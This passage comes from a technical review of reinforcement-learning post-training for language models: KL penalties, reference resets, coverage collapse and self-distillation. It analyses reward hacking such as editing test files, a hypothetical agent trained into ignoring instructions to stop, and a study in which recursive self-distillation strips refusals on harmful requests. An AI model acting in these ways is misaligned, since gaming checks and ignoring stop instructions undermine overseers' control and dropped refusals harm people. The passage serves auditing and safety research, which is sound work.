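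The analysis so far treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. Li and colleagues built an environment to isolate the effect of sharing weights. A transformer with 101,706 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers kept the number of mistakes constant and varied how many problems shared the same mistake.

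The mechanism is easy to follow in an idealised case. Suppose a wrong answer is equally likely on every prompt and learning carries over equally between prompts. A prompt that accepts the answer pushes it up with strength $1-V$, since that is how far its reward exceeds the average. A prompt that rejects it pushes it down with strength $V$. If a share $u$ of prompts accept it, the net push is

$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

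Training makes a mistake that is accepted on half the prompts more likely while the model passes less than half the time, and less likely afterwards. If the mistake is accepted on only one prompt, training discourages it on nearly every prompt. In a real network, the effect also depends on which prompts the model tends to get wrong and how strongly training on one prompt affects the others.

Before RL, 12.8% of accepted responses were wrong. After training with exact gradients and the Adam optimiser, this fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own mistake. When all 64 problems shared one mistake, it averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% between repeats. The difference was much larger with GRPO on sampled responses, where the share of hacks fell by 10 percentage points with separate mistakes and rose by 66 with a shared one. When every problem had its own copy of the network, sharing a mistake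 made almost no difference.

Filtering predicts too much hacking in some conditions and far too little in others. Li and colleagues suggest this may be why earlier studies disagree about whether RL amplifies reward hacking or merely inherits it. A flaw in one task's test suite can be exploited only on that task, while a trick such as editing the test file works across tasks. They have not tested this explanation on a language model, and in their toy setting the direction of the effect sometimes depended on the learning rate.

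A KL penalty pulled the model back towards the filter's prediction, which did not always help. The penalty preserves the proportions of behaviours in the prior, including undesirable ones. When each problem had its own mistake, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 cancelled the fall in hacking and cut true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The researchers also compared two patches to the verifier that removed the same number of mistakes. One fixed a mistake common to all the problems, and the other fixed scattered mistakes. True accuracy was 8 points higher with the first patch than with the second, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% with both patches, so the training curve would not have revealed the difference.

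Cheng and colleagues derive a similar effect for prompts that are not in the training set at all. In their model, the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out, using fixed features of the prompt. Let $c_i$ be the overlap between a new prompt $x'$ and training prompt $i$, and let $v_i(z)$ be 1 if strategy $z$ is valid on prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise. For small β, the result amounts to

$$\ln\frac{\pi(B\mid x')}{\pi(A\mid x')}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(B\mid x')}{\pi_0(A\mid x')}+\frac1\beta\sum_i c_i\big[v_i(B)-v_i(A)\big].$$

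The switching condition applies here too, but with the prompt's own reward gap replaced by one carried over from other prompts. Suppose the earlier agent, which stops 98% of the time when told to, is trained only on prompts that contain no instruction to stop, and that carrying on to the end always succeeds in training while stopping early always fails. If the overlaps add up to only 0.05, the probability of carrying on despite an instruction to stop rises from 2% to 3.3% at β = 0.1, and to 75% at β = 0.01.

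The numbers are invented, and real networks change their features as they learn. But the example shows a weakness in the case for dropping the penalty. The policy stays near its prior only where nothing similar earns a different reward elsewhere, and the smaller β is, the less similarity is needed to move the policy away.

### Does RL go beyond the starting model?

Sampling sets the remaining limit. Lee and colleagues restate a theorem by Wu and colleagues (2025) that RLVR cannot give a noticeable probability to a correct response that was too rare under the reference policy for the run to detect. The theorem depends mainly on this assumption about detection.

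The limit also moves during training, so an answer that is out of reach at the start may be well within reach later. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. At DAPO's batch size, the solution appears about once in 120 training steps. If training on other prompts first makes one of the two steps common, the solution appears about eight times in every training step.

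Researchers have mostly debated this limit by comparing pass@k scores. In Cheng and colleagues' summary of the debate, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many, which suggests that RL only makes existing abilities more reliable. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported wider coverage after much longer training. Wen and colleagues (2026) showed that the comparison can change when one checks the reasoning as well as the final answer.

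That last objection is a serious one in mathematics. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a base model with varied outputs gets some credit for lucky guesses. Uniform random guessing would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time.

Formal proofs avoid this problem because a proof checker verifies every step. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on 9,600 statements in the proof language Lean. The trained model did better than the original when each had up to 16 attempts, but worse when each had many more. They then ranked the correct proofs for each theorem by how likely they had been before training. GRPO usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs but almost never raised that of the least likely.

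He and colleagues suspect that the optimiser causes this bias, since the objective rewards a given relative increase in probability equally for any correct proof. They countered it by reducing the reward for the more likely correct proofs by up to a quarter. Their best variant, which also took two passes over each batch and used a KL coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.02, solved 8,065 of the training theorems during the run. Ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the original model solved 7,707 when sampled equally often. Coverage improved under a stronger KL penalty, so the penalty was not the main obstacle to reaching rare proofs.

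In a newer study, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, and the results varied by task. On mathematics benchmarks, the first-attempt score usually rose while the score within 1,024 attempts fell. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, both scores rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a coding benchmark.

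Under this explanation, RL can change coverage without creating new strategies. With 1,024 attempts, the score depends mainly on problems that the model solves around once in a thousand tries. Coverage grows when training happens to favour the rare strategies these problems need, and shrinks when training suppresses those strategies.

They also compared the strategies themselves on 240 questions, with 16 responses per question from each model. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model (2.7 on average, down from 3.2), yet 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses. Some of these strategies may be new, but a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time still has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

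The evidence so far is consistent with RL mostly redistributing probability among behaviours the starting model could already produce, sometimes making very rare ones much more likely. This restrains the policy less than it might seem, because a large RL run can repeatedly sample behaviours too rare to appear in the few hundred responses an auditor checks.

### Rewards with ties

Reward decides between outcomes that earn different amounts, and the prior has most of its influence among outcomes that earn the same. This affects retargetability in the formal sense. For the agent told to stop, the earlier calculation gave reward 1 to a single outcome, and below β = 0.219 two of the three possible rewards favoured carrying on. Now suppose that two outcomes earn 1 and the third earns 0. The prior is still 0.98 for stopping (A) and 0.01 for each way of carrying on (B1 and B2). With a vanishing penalty,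 the results are:

| Outcomes with reward 1 | Probability of A | Probability of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | A |
| A and B2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | A |
| B1 and B2 | 0 | 1 | B |

The policy favours stopping under two of the rewards and carrying on under only one. No permutation can turn both of the first two rewards into the third, so the process is not retargetable from A to B, however small β becomes. Removing the penalty leaves this two-to-one split unchanged, because the exact gradient then pushes the policy even further towards A in the first two rows. A utility maximiser that broke ties at random would never favour A here. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers that rule, but not one that breaks ties in favour of what the pretrained model already did.

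The same recipe can therefore be retargetable over one family of rewards and not over another. Verifiers that only accept or reject give many outcomes the same reward, and these ties are the strongest reason to expect the prior to survive without a penalty. But a small bonus for length or format breaks them, and a reward on other prompts that share the relevant features can too. An auditor should check whether any term of the reward, on any group of training prompts, increases when the model shows the behavior in question. If none does, the prior's odds are a reasonable first forecast of which outcome will win, but not of how often it will win.

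## Resetting the reference policy

A KL penalty limits a policy's total movement only while the reference policy stays fixed. Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with a copy of the current policy. After each reset, the penalty measures distance from that copy. Some also restart the optimiser, which clears the running averages of past gradients that Adam and similar optimisers use to scale each step.

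### DeepSeek's fixed interval and NVIDIA's eight runs

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a KL coefficient of β = 0.001 for R1-Zero and a new reference policy every 400 steps. The run lasted 10,400 steps, so it had 26 of these intervals, each with about 200,000 responses. DeepSeek used the same coefficient and interval in the first RL stage of R1. It says that the policy can move far from the initial reference over thousands of steps of training on long reasoning, and that updating the reference periodically balances exploration against stability. *DAPO* makes the same observation about long reasoning but drops the KL penalty instead.

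In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight consecutive runs, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. The tasks were mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and, from the third run, instruction following. The team kept a small penalty (β = 0.0001) because, in its view, the case for removing the penalty often applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Its own model started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote coherent chains of reasoning, so the team saw value in staying near it. In a separate test, plain GRPO without a penalty lost most of its entropy early, and adding the penalty reduced this drop.

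The team also observed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. To counter this, it applied a "hard reset" to both the reference and the optimiser when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, 8,000-token limit | Scores rose, then training became unstable and they fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
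| 3 | Added instruction-following data | Responses suddenly lengthened as the model repeated answers without stopping |
| 4 and 5 | Penalised responses that did not end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter; gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, two hard resets | Scores and response length rose |
| 8 | 16,000-token limit, 16 responses per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

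The second run is the best evidence that resetting helped. When the team extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. With a reset and the same settings, validation scores recovered and kept improving. In other cases, progress stalled while the KL divergence from the reference suddenly jumped, and a reset restored progress.

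Each hard reset changed both the reference policy and the optimiser's state, so their effects can't be separated. At β = 0.0001, the penalty for a response 100 nats from the reference is 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the average penalty was probably too small to stall training. A few tokens with very large gradients under the $k_3$ estimator might have stalled it, as might the optimiser's outdated averages. The later runs also changed the data, the reward and the sampling, so the overall gains (14.7% on mathematics, 54.8% on logic puzzles) don't measure the effect of resets. Some of the gain on logic puzzles came from formatting, since the starting model put its answers in a box instead of the required tags.

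### The effective β after several rounds

Suppose that every round finds its exact optimum. The closed form then applies to each round, with the previous round's policy in place of the prior:

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta},\qquad\dots\qquad \pi_t\propto\pi_0\,e^{t\,r/\beta}.$$

The last expression is the optimum of a single round against the original model with an effective penalty coefficient of β/t, which tends to zero as the resets continue. If β varies between rounds, the effective β after $t$ rounds is $1/(1/\beta_1+\dots+1/\beta_t)$. For example, two rounds at 0.3 and 0.1 are equivalent to one round at 0.075.

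For R1-Zero, 26 rounds with β = 0.001 would give an effective β of about 0.00004. This is a rough estimate, because GRPO departs from the plain objective and the 400 steps in each round may not be enough to reach the optimum.

Take the earlier agent that stops when told to 98% of the time (A) and has two ways of carrying on, with prior probability 1% each. The developer rewards the first of these, B1, at β = 0.5. With a fixed reference, the agent would go on stopping 92% of the time. With resets, it does the following:

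| Round | Probability of A | Probability of B1 | KL from current reference (nats) | KL from original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.069 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.638 | 0.355 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.803 | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.968 | 0.12 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.02 | 4.56 |

The result switches in the third round, when the effective β falls from 0.25 to 0.167 and passes this example's switching point of about 0.219. Rewarding B2 instead would switch the result to B2 in the same round, while rewarding A would leave the agent stopping. The process therefore behaves like the stubborn rule for two rounds and becomes retargetable in the third, even though the reward and β itself stay the same.

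Every round looks tightly constrained. With rewards between 0 and 1, a round can end at most $1/(8\beta^2)$ nats from its reference, which is 0.5 nats here, and the largest value in the table is 0.42. The five rounds' KLs add up to less than 1 nat, but the policy ends 4.56 nats from the original model. The KL from the current reference is smallest in the fifth round, when the agent almost never stops.

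Each round adds $1/\beta=2$ to the log-odds of B1 against A. At that rate, seven rounds are enough to overcome prior odds of a million to one, provided that training samples the rare outcome. But if A and B1 both receive a reward of 1, A remains 98 times as likely as B1 after any number of exact rounds.

### Coverage collapse

The formula gives the target policy for each round, but gradient training still has to reach it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reaching the target can be the main difficulty when the reference is fixed or absent.

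They measure how readily a policy produces the best-rewarded responses by

$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

where $Y^*_x$ is the set of best responses to prompt $x$. This is the average number of samples needed to see one of them, so a low $C_\pi$ means good coverage. If the original model needs six samples, one would hope that RL could find and reinforce the best response at modest cost. But RL samples from the policy in training, which can lose the coverage that the original model had.

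One of their examples has a single prompt and 102 possible responses. The best response earns 1 and starts with a probability of 1/16. A runner-up earns 0.8 and starts at 1/3. The other hundred earn nothing and share the remaining probability. The average reward at the start is 0.33. If each response has its own adjustable score, the exact gradient of the reward changes that score in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average:

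$$\text{best: }\tfrac1{16}\,(1-0.33)\approx0.042,\qquad \text{runner-up: }\tfrac13\,(0.8-0.33)\approx0.157.$$

The second-best response's score rises almost four times as fast because the policy produces that response more often. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the best response is less likely than before, even though it has the highest reward and the average reward has gone up. The same mechanism widens the gap between two equally rewarded answers when one starts out more likely, but here it favors a response with a lower reward.

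A KL penalty towards the original model does not change the first step, since its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference. Later the penalty has to be weak, or the policy could never get close to the maximum reward. Reverse KL also increases only slightly as the policy loses behaviour, so the penalty has a noticeable effect only after the best response has nearly vanished.

The theorem uses a harsher version of this example. The best response earns 1 and starts at 1/6, the runner-up earns $1-3\varepsilon$ and starts at 1/3, and about $1/\varepsilon$ worthless responses share the other half. If gradient ascent with a learning rate $\alpha\le1/5$ is to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward and stay there, the number of steps $T$ must satisfy

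$$T\;\ge\;\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

This holds for every β, including zero. With $\alpha=1/5$, the minimum number of steps is about 680 for $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 57 billion for $\varepsilon=0.0001$. In the second case, the probability of the best response falls below one in ten billion during training, while the average reward keeps rising. Sampling from the original model would have found that response within about six attempts.

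The result holds without sampling noise or interference between prompts, so the weakness is in the objective itself. But in this construction a stalled run already earns nearly all the reward, because the second-best response earns only $3\varepsilon$ less than the best. The collapse matters in practice if that small gap in reward represents something people care about, or if milder collapses with larger gaps are common in real runs, but the theorem establishes neither.

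### Why resets avoid the collapse

Resets let training reach the final policy over several rounds, so the penalty in each round can be strong. A strong penalty keeps each round's target close to its starting point, so there is little chance that the policy loses the best response before reaching it.

In the example with 102 responses, Huang and colleagues used β ≈ 0.042 for the fixed reference and β ≈ 1.28 with resets. With β ≈ 1.28, each round's target multiplies the weight of the best response by 2.18 and that of the runner-up by 1.87, so the best response's weight grows relative to all the others. Gradient ascent first reached an average reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps with the fixed reference, 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps, and 520 steps with a reset every 10.

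The general convergence rate follows from the effective β. After $t$ exact rounds, $\pi_t$ is the best policy for a penalty of β/t towards the original model. It therefore scores at least as well as the original model restricted to its best responses. That restricted policy earns the maximum reward $r^*$, and its KL from the original is $\ln(1/\pi_0(Y^*))$. Averaging over prompts gives

$$r^*-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]\;\le\;\frac{\beta\,\ln C_{\pi_0}}{t}.$$

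If the original model produces a best response once in 1,000 samples and β = 1, then 100 rounds bring the average reward to within 0.07 of the maximum. This bound depends only logarithmically on the original model's coverage.

Training never solves a round exactly, but the main theorem allows for small errors. If each of $T$ rounds ends within $1/(64\,C_{\pi_0}T^2\ln(eT))$ nats of its target, nearly the same rate holds. On most prompts, the policy also stays at least half as likely as the original model to give a best response. For 100 rounds and a coverage of 1,000, this tolerance is about $3\times10^{-10}$ nats, far below the noise in any practical KL estimate.

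To prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO can meet the tolerance efficiently, Huang and colleagues also assume that the policy is softmax-linear, meaning that $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp(\phi(x,y)^\top\theta)$ with fixed features $\phi$, and that the reward is linear in the same features. RL on a real language model changes the features too. The analysis also treats a complete response as one choice and an episode as one prompt, so it does not cover an agent that acts over many turns. The theory gives a good reason to expect resets to help optimisation, but it does not estimate how much they help in a run like DeepSeek's.

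### Good coverage with a weaker anchor

Preserving coverage does not preserve the prior, because the guarantee protects only the responses with the highest reward, whatever they are. In the example of the agent told to stop, coverage improves from one sample in a hundred to nearly every sample when the developer rewards B1. The original model stopped 98% of the time, but after five rounds the model almost never stops, and this does not violate the guarantee.

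Coverage collapse can even act as an accidental anchor. In the theorem's example, with a fixed reference or none, a run of practical length settles on whichever of the top two responses was more likely at the start, even if their rewards are swapped. With resets, the policy settles on whichever has the higher reward. Resets therefore make training more sensitive to small differences in reward. Developers want this sensitivity in an optimiser, but it also makes the process more retargetable.

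### Resets compared with a falling β

If $t$ rounds are equivalent to a penalty of β/t, a developer could keep the reference fixed and lower β on the same schedule. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of summaries labelled by a larger "gold" reward model. RL used only the smaller model, and the gold model then scored the results.

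With Pythia 1B, the researchers found that lowering β to β/i in round $i$, while keeping the original reference, gave a better gold score than any constant β, and that resetting the reference gave a better score still. In a related comparison, they trained one policy at a constant β of 0.06 and another at 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps. By step 1,200, after six rounds, the second policy's effective β had fallen to 0.05, close to that of the first. The two policies then scored similarly on the reward model used in training, but the one with resets had a clearly higher gold score.

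The equal optima cannot explain this difference. In fact, if every earlier round was exact, the two methods share more than an optimum. Substituting the formula for $\pi_{t-1}$ into the objective for round $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{t-1})=t\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac{\beta}{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big)+\text{constant}.$$

The objective with resets is the same as the objective with a falling β, apart from a scale factor. The difference in results must therefore come from training, which ended its rounds away from the exact optimum. A reset uses the policy that training actually reached as the new reference and applies the full β to any movement away from it. With a falling β, the penalty is still measured from the original model, regardless of where the last round ended.

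According to the paper, resets work by keeping the policy in a region where the reward model is accurate. In one Pythia run, the gradient's size jumped after each reset and fell late in the round, after the reward had levelled off. The amount of reward the policy lost under slight perturbations of its weights fell too, as did the reward model's error on the policy's own summaries. Longer rounds gave better results, which fits this account, but required more computation.

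Given this identity, gradually lowering β from a high starting value should also avoid much of the coverage collapse, because each round begins near its target. Huang and colleagues compare resets with a constant β, so resets could have a smaller advantage over a well-chosen β schedule than the step counts suggest.

Resets do not always beat an ordinary penalty. They raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary from 62% to 78% for Pythia 1B and from 54% to 70% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as judge, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model won 49% of comparisons when trained with resets and 53% when trained with a fixed reference. Where resets do help, they can reduce how much the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes, but also how much the prior counteracts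 a reward that is itself wrong.

### Auditing a run with resets

After every reset, the auditor should keep logging the KL from the original checkpoint, on both training and safety prompts. It is a warning sign if the KL from the current reference peaks at about the same height in each round while the KL from the original checkpoint keeps climbing. As the example shows, the peaks can even shrink while the policy completes a switch.

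Tracking particular behaviours by round is more sensitive. Under the exact formula, the log-odds between two outcomes change by the same amount in every round. In the table, the log-odds of B1 against A go from −4.6 at the start to −2.6, −0.6 and 1.4. The agent still stops 92% of the time after the first round, but a line through the first two points already predicts that B1 will overtake A in the third. Real runs will not follow the line exactly, and estimating the log-odds of a rare behaviour takes many samples. Still, a steady trend over two or three rounds is a good reason to test the next checkpoint before training continues.

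The auditor should also ask which checkpoint became the reference at each reset. NVIDIA's team reset the run when something had gone wrong. If developers copy the policy after it has picked up a fault, the penalty then discourages any correction of that fault. Using an earlier snapshot avoids this, as long as someone has checked that it predates the fault.

Some recipes reset the reference without a setting by that name. For the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a loss which, in simplified form, is

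$$\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for the prompt and $\pi_t$ is the latest policy. There is no separate KL penalty, but Huang and colleagues show that the loss aims at approximately the same target as a round of KL-penalised training, so each update of $\pi_t$ acts as a reset. Another variant uses a running average of the policy's weights as the reference, which then moves a little at every step.

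Developers who want the benefits of resets without unlimited drift could add a second, fixed penalty towards the original model, with its own coefficient $\beta_0$. If each round is solved exactly, the policy then approaches $\pi_0e^{r/\beta_0}$, normalised. With $\beta_0=0.3$, the agent in the example would still stop at least 77% of the time after any number of resets. This requires memory and computation for a second frozen model, and the reward can change the policy no more than it could in a single round at β = 0.3.

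## Self-training and on-policy distillation in repeated rounds

When developers reset the reference policy, the reward still guides training in every round. A model can also train on its own outputs, or towards a teacher model's token probabilities, with a weaker reward or none. Four loops of this kind are common: fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, self-play on tasks the model writes, on-policy distillation from a separate teacher, and self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model given a hint.

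### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, describe a recipe called STaR as the backbone of self-training for reasoning. It has four steps:

1. The model samples answers to a set of problems.
2. A verifier discards the wrong answers.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on the rest.
4. The updated model goes back to step 1.

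Let $v(y)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $V_0$ be the original model's success rate. If fine-tuning fits the filtered answers exactly, then

$$\pi_1(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,v(y)}{V_0},\qquad \pi_2(y)=\frac{\pi_1(y)\,v(y)}{V_1}=\pi_1(y),$$

because every answer from $\pi_1$ is correct and so $V_1=1$. The second round changes nothing, and neither does any later one. The policy stops $\ln(1/V_0)$ nats from the original, which is 1.2 nats for a problem that the model solved 30% of the time. The loss never mentions the original prior, but the result still keeps that prior's odds among the correct answers.

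In practice, each round uses a finite number of samples, and the sampling errors accumulate. Suppose a problem has two correct answers that earn the same reward, the model gives them at odds of 2 to 1, and each round fits the model exactly to five correct samples. Averaged over many runs, the shares stay at two thirds and one third. But the average chance that two new correct samples differ falls by a fifth each round, from 44% at the start to about 5% after ten rounds. By then the model has nearly always settled on one answer, and in about a third of runs that is the initially rarer one.

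Even unfiltered self-training can make a model worse. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on a fixed dataset of its own outputs. In theory this should leave the model unchanged, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell. According to the company, noise in the first updates moves the model slightly away from the data, and the gap then widens as the model keeps changing. Generating new samples in each round reduces this problem. Developers can also restart every round from the original weights, so that fitting errors accumulate only through the samples.

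### Self-play on new tasks

Self-play adds a first step in which the model writes the problems. In R-Zero, a "challenger" and a "solver" start from the same base model and train together without human-written tasks. The challenger poses problems at the edge of what the solver can do, the solver samples answers, and a verifier or some substitute for one scores them. Both roles update before the next batch of problems.

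Repeatedly filtering for correct answers can keep changing the model if each round uses new problems. Suppose the model's usual strategy succeeds on 60% of new problems, and a strategy it uses 1% of the time succeeds on 90%. Keeping only correct answers multiplies the rare strategy's odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If training reproduced the distribution of the kept answers exactly, a second round on the same problems would add nothing. But if each round brings new problems and the preference for a strategy carries over to them, ten rounds multiply the odds by 58, and the strategy's share rises from 1% to 37%. The rare strategy could be more careful reasoning or a trick that passes weak tests.

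Nothing in this loop refers to the original prior, and the task distribution also changes. A program that checks the answers at least stays fixed, but where none exists, some systems reward agreement among the model's own samples. If 60% of the samples give one answer and 40% another, the majority answer is treated as correct and exact filtering raises its share to 100%, whether or not it is true. The loop then only sharpens what the prior already favored. Chen, Wang and Qu describe collapse as the default in self-play when developers fail to control either the data entering training or the reward's link to something external.

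### On-policy distillation from a separate teacher

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. The on-policy version works as follows:

1. The student writes a response.
2. The teacher reads the response and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

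The usual loss is the reverse KL from the teacher,

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

This is the KL penalty with the reward removed and the teacher $\pi_T$ in place of the reference policy. It reaches its minimum of zero when the student equals the teacher. The student therefore ends at a distance of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_0)$ from its starting point, and more rounds with the same teacher do not increase that distance. In the earlier example of an agent told to stop, five rounds with resets produced a policy that almost always carries on and is 4.56 nats from the original. A copy of the original that learns from this policy also ends 4.56 nats away.

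Distillation does not always give the student most of its teachers' gains. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to combine six specialist models into the checkpoint from which all six had started. Each specialist had gone through large-scale supervised fine-tuning and then RL. Ordinary on-policy distillation recovered only 30% of the specialists' average improvement, and the student scored lower on agent tasks than it had before distillation. Recovery rose to 97% when they first averaged the weights of the student and all six specialists, and also improved the choice of prompts and weighting. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-8B student recovered about 97% or more with either on-policy distillation or well-tuned fine-tuning on the teachers' own outputs. Liang and colleagues attribute such differences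 to how far the specialists have moved from the shared checkpoint.

One variant does accumulate distance from the starting model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) transfers the change that RL made to a small model into a student model. The researchers applied two such changes, from separately trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, to Qwen3-1.7B one after the other. If the student learns each change exactly, the two shifts in log-odds add up, and the student can end further from its starting point than either small model did from its own.

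### Self-distillation with a hint

Self-distillation follows the same steps, but the teacher is the student's own network with extra text in its prompt, such as a worked solution, a comment on the last attempt or an instruction. The student has to reproduce the teacher's behaviour without seeing that text. The method is convenient because it needs no stronger model.

The pull comes from the difference that the hint makes. For a hint $f$, define

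$$s_t(y)=\ln\pi_t(y\mid x,f)-\ln\pi_t(y\mid x).$$

If every round matches the teacher exactly and the updated student then becomes the next teacher, after $n$ rounds

$$\ln\pi_n(y\mid x)=\ln\pi_0(y\mid x)+\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}s_t(y).$$

If each round is solved exactly and the reference is then reset, the result has the same form, with $r/\beta$ in place of $s_t$, so the hint's effect on the model itself acts as a reward.

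Suppose the agent stops 98% of the time when told to, and a hint that the user values finished work raises the log-odds of carrying on by 0.5 nats. The result depends on whether developers refresh the teacher and whether the hint keeps its effect:

| Round | Carries on, frozen teacher | Carries on, refreshed teacher, constant effect | Carries on, refreshed teacher, effect shrinks by a fifth each round |
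|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 13% | 8% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 53% | 14% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 75% | 16% |

A frozen teacher keeps training tied to the original model, specifically to how that model would behave with the hint. Refreshing the teacher each round removes this tie. If every round then has the same effect of 0.5 nats, ten rounds add 5 nats. If the effect instead shrinks by a fifth each round, the total never exceeds 2.5 nats and the probability of carrying on never exceeds 20%.

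A student can drift from the base model even when its teacher is frozen. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) trained 27 small adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, with the teacher frozen at the starting weights and given demonstrations, feedback or rephrased questions as hints. The KL from the base model ranged from 0.02 to 4.10 nats per token, and it depended more on the content of the hint than on whether a larger model or the student's own model wrote it. The adapter with 4.10 nats per token gave very short answers to logic questions, so its KL per response was 20.6 nats. A mathematics adapter with only 0.09 nats per token had 40.4 per response. Accuracy on five unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 3 points on average.

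### Misalignment from harmless cues

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (October 2026), Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang reported that self-distillation with a refreshed teacher can remove a model's refusals even when every initial training answer is safe. After every update, the changed model became the next teacher. They used 20 harmful requests that the starting models all refused or answered safely. The hint was a fixed phrase, either "Excellent" or "I like Owls", with "Do not help with my request" as a control.

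They compared an on-policy version, in which the student answers without the cue and the teacher then rescores that answer with the cue, and an off-policy version, in which the model writes an answer with the cue and the student learns to produce it without the cue. The main measure was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that did not include the training prompts. A judge model decides whether each response complies with the request.

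Off-policy training with the cue "Excellent" raised compliance from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. On-policy training with the same cue raised compliance to between 47% and 57% for the two models, and on-policy training with "I like Owls" raised it to 73% for Qwen3. The control cue left compliance about the same or lowered it. Results followed a similar pattern on StrongREJECT, a second benchmark that grades how harmful an answer is.

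Training on the model's own samples usually keeps changes small, and on-policy training was milder than off-policy training here, but it was not a reliable safeguard. When half of the 20 prompts were harmless, on-policy training took Phi-4 to 98%, compared with 94% for off-policy training. The main comparison is also uneven, because the selected on-policy checkpoints had seen the prompts 20 to 50 times at lower learning rates, while the off-policy ones had seen them 3 to 6 times.

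Two control experiments suggest that refreshing the teacher caused the rise in compliance. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original teacher's 20 safe answers slightly lowered compliance, and off-policy distillation with the teacher frozen at its starting weights did not raise it.

The constant-shift arithmetic does not explain the result. Before any training, adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the prompt left compliance unchanged or lowered it, and a fixed effect of that kind would never add up to more compliance. Either the cue's effect must have changed as the weights did, or small shifts in the wording must have carried over to the decision to refuse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize the second. The KL from the starting model grew over training and was largest at the first few tokens of the response, where a model typically begins a refusal or an answer. An auditor therefore cannot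 establish that repeated training with a cue is safe by testing it once on the starting model.

The effect grew with model size across six Qwen3 models. With off-policy training and "Excellent", compliance fell slightly in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and rose by 64 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Smaller models were more compliant to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise. The researchers also note that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompt, so the same cue gives a stronger training signal.

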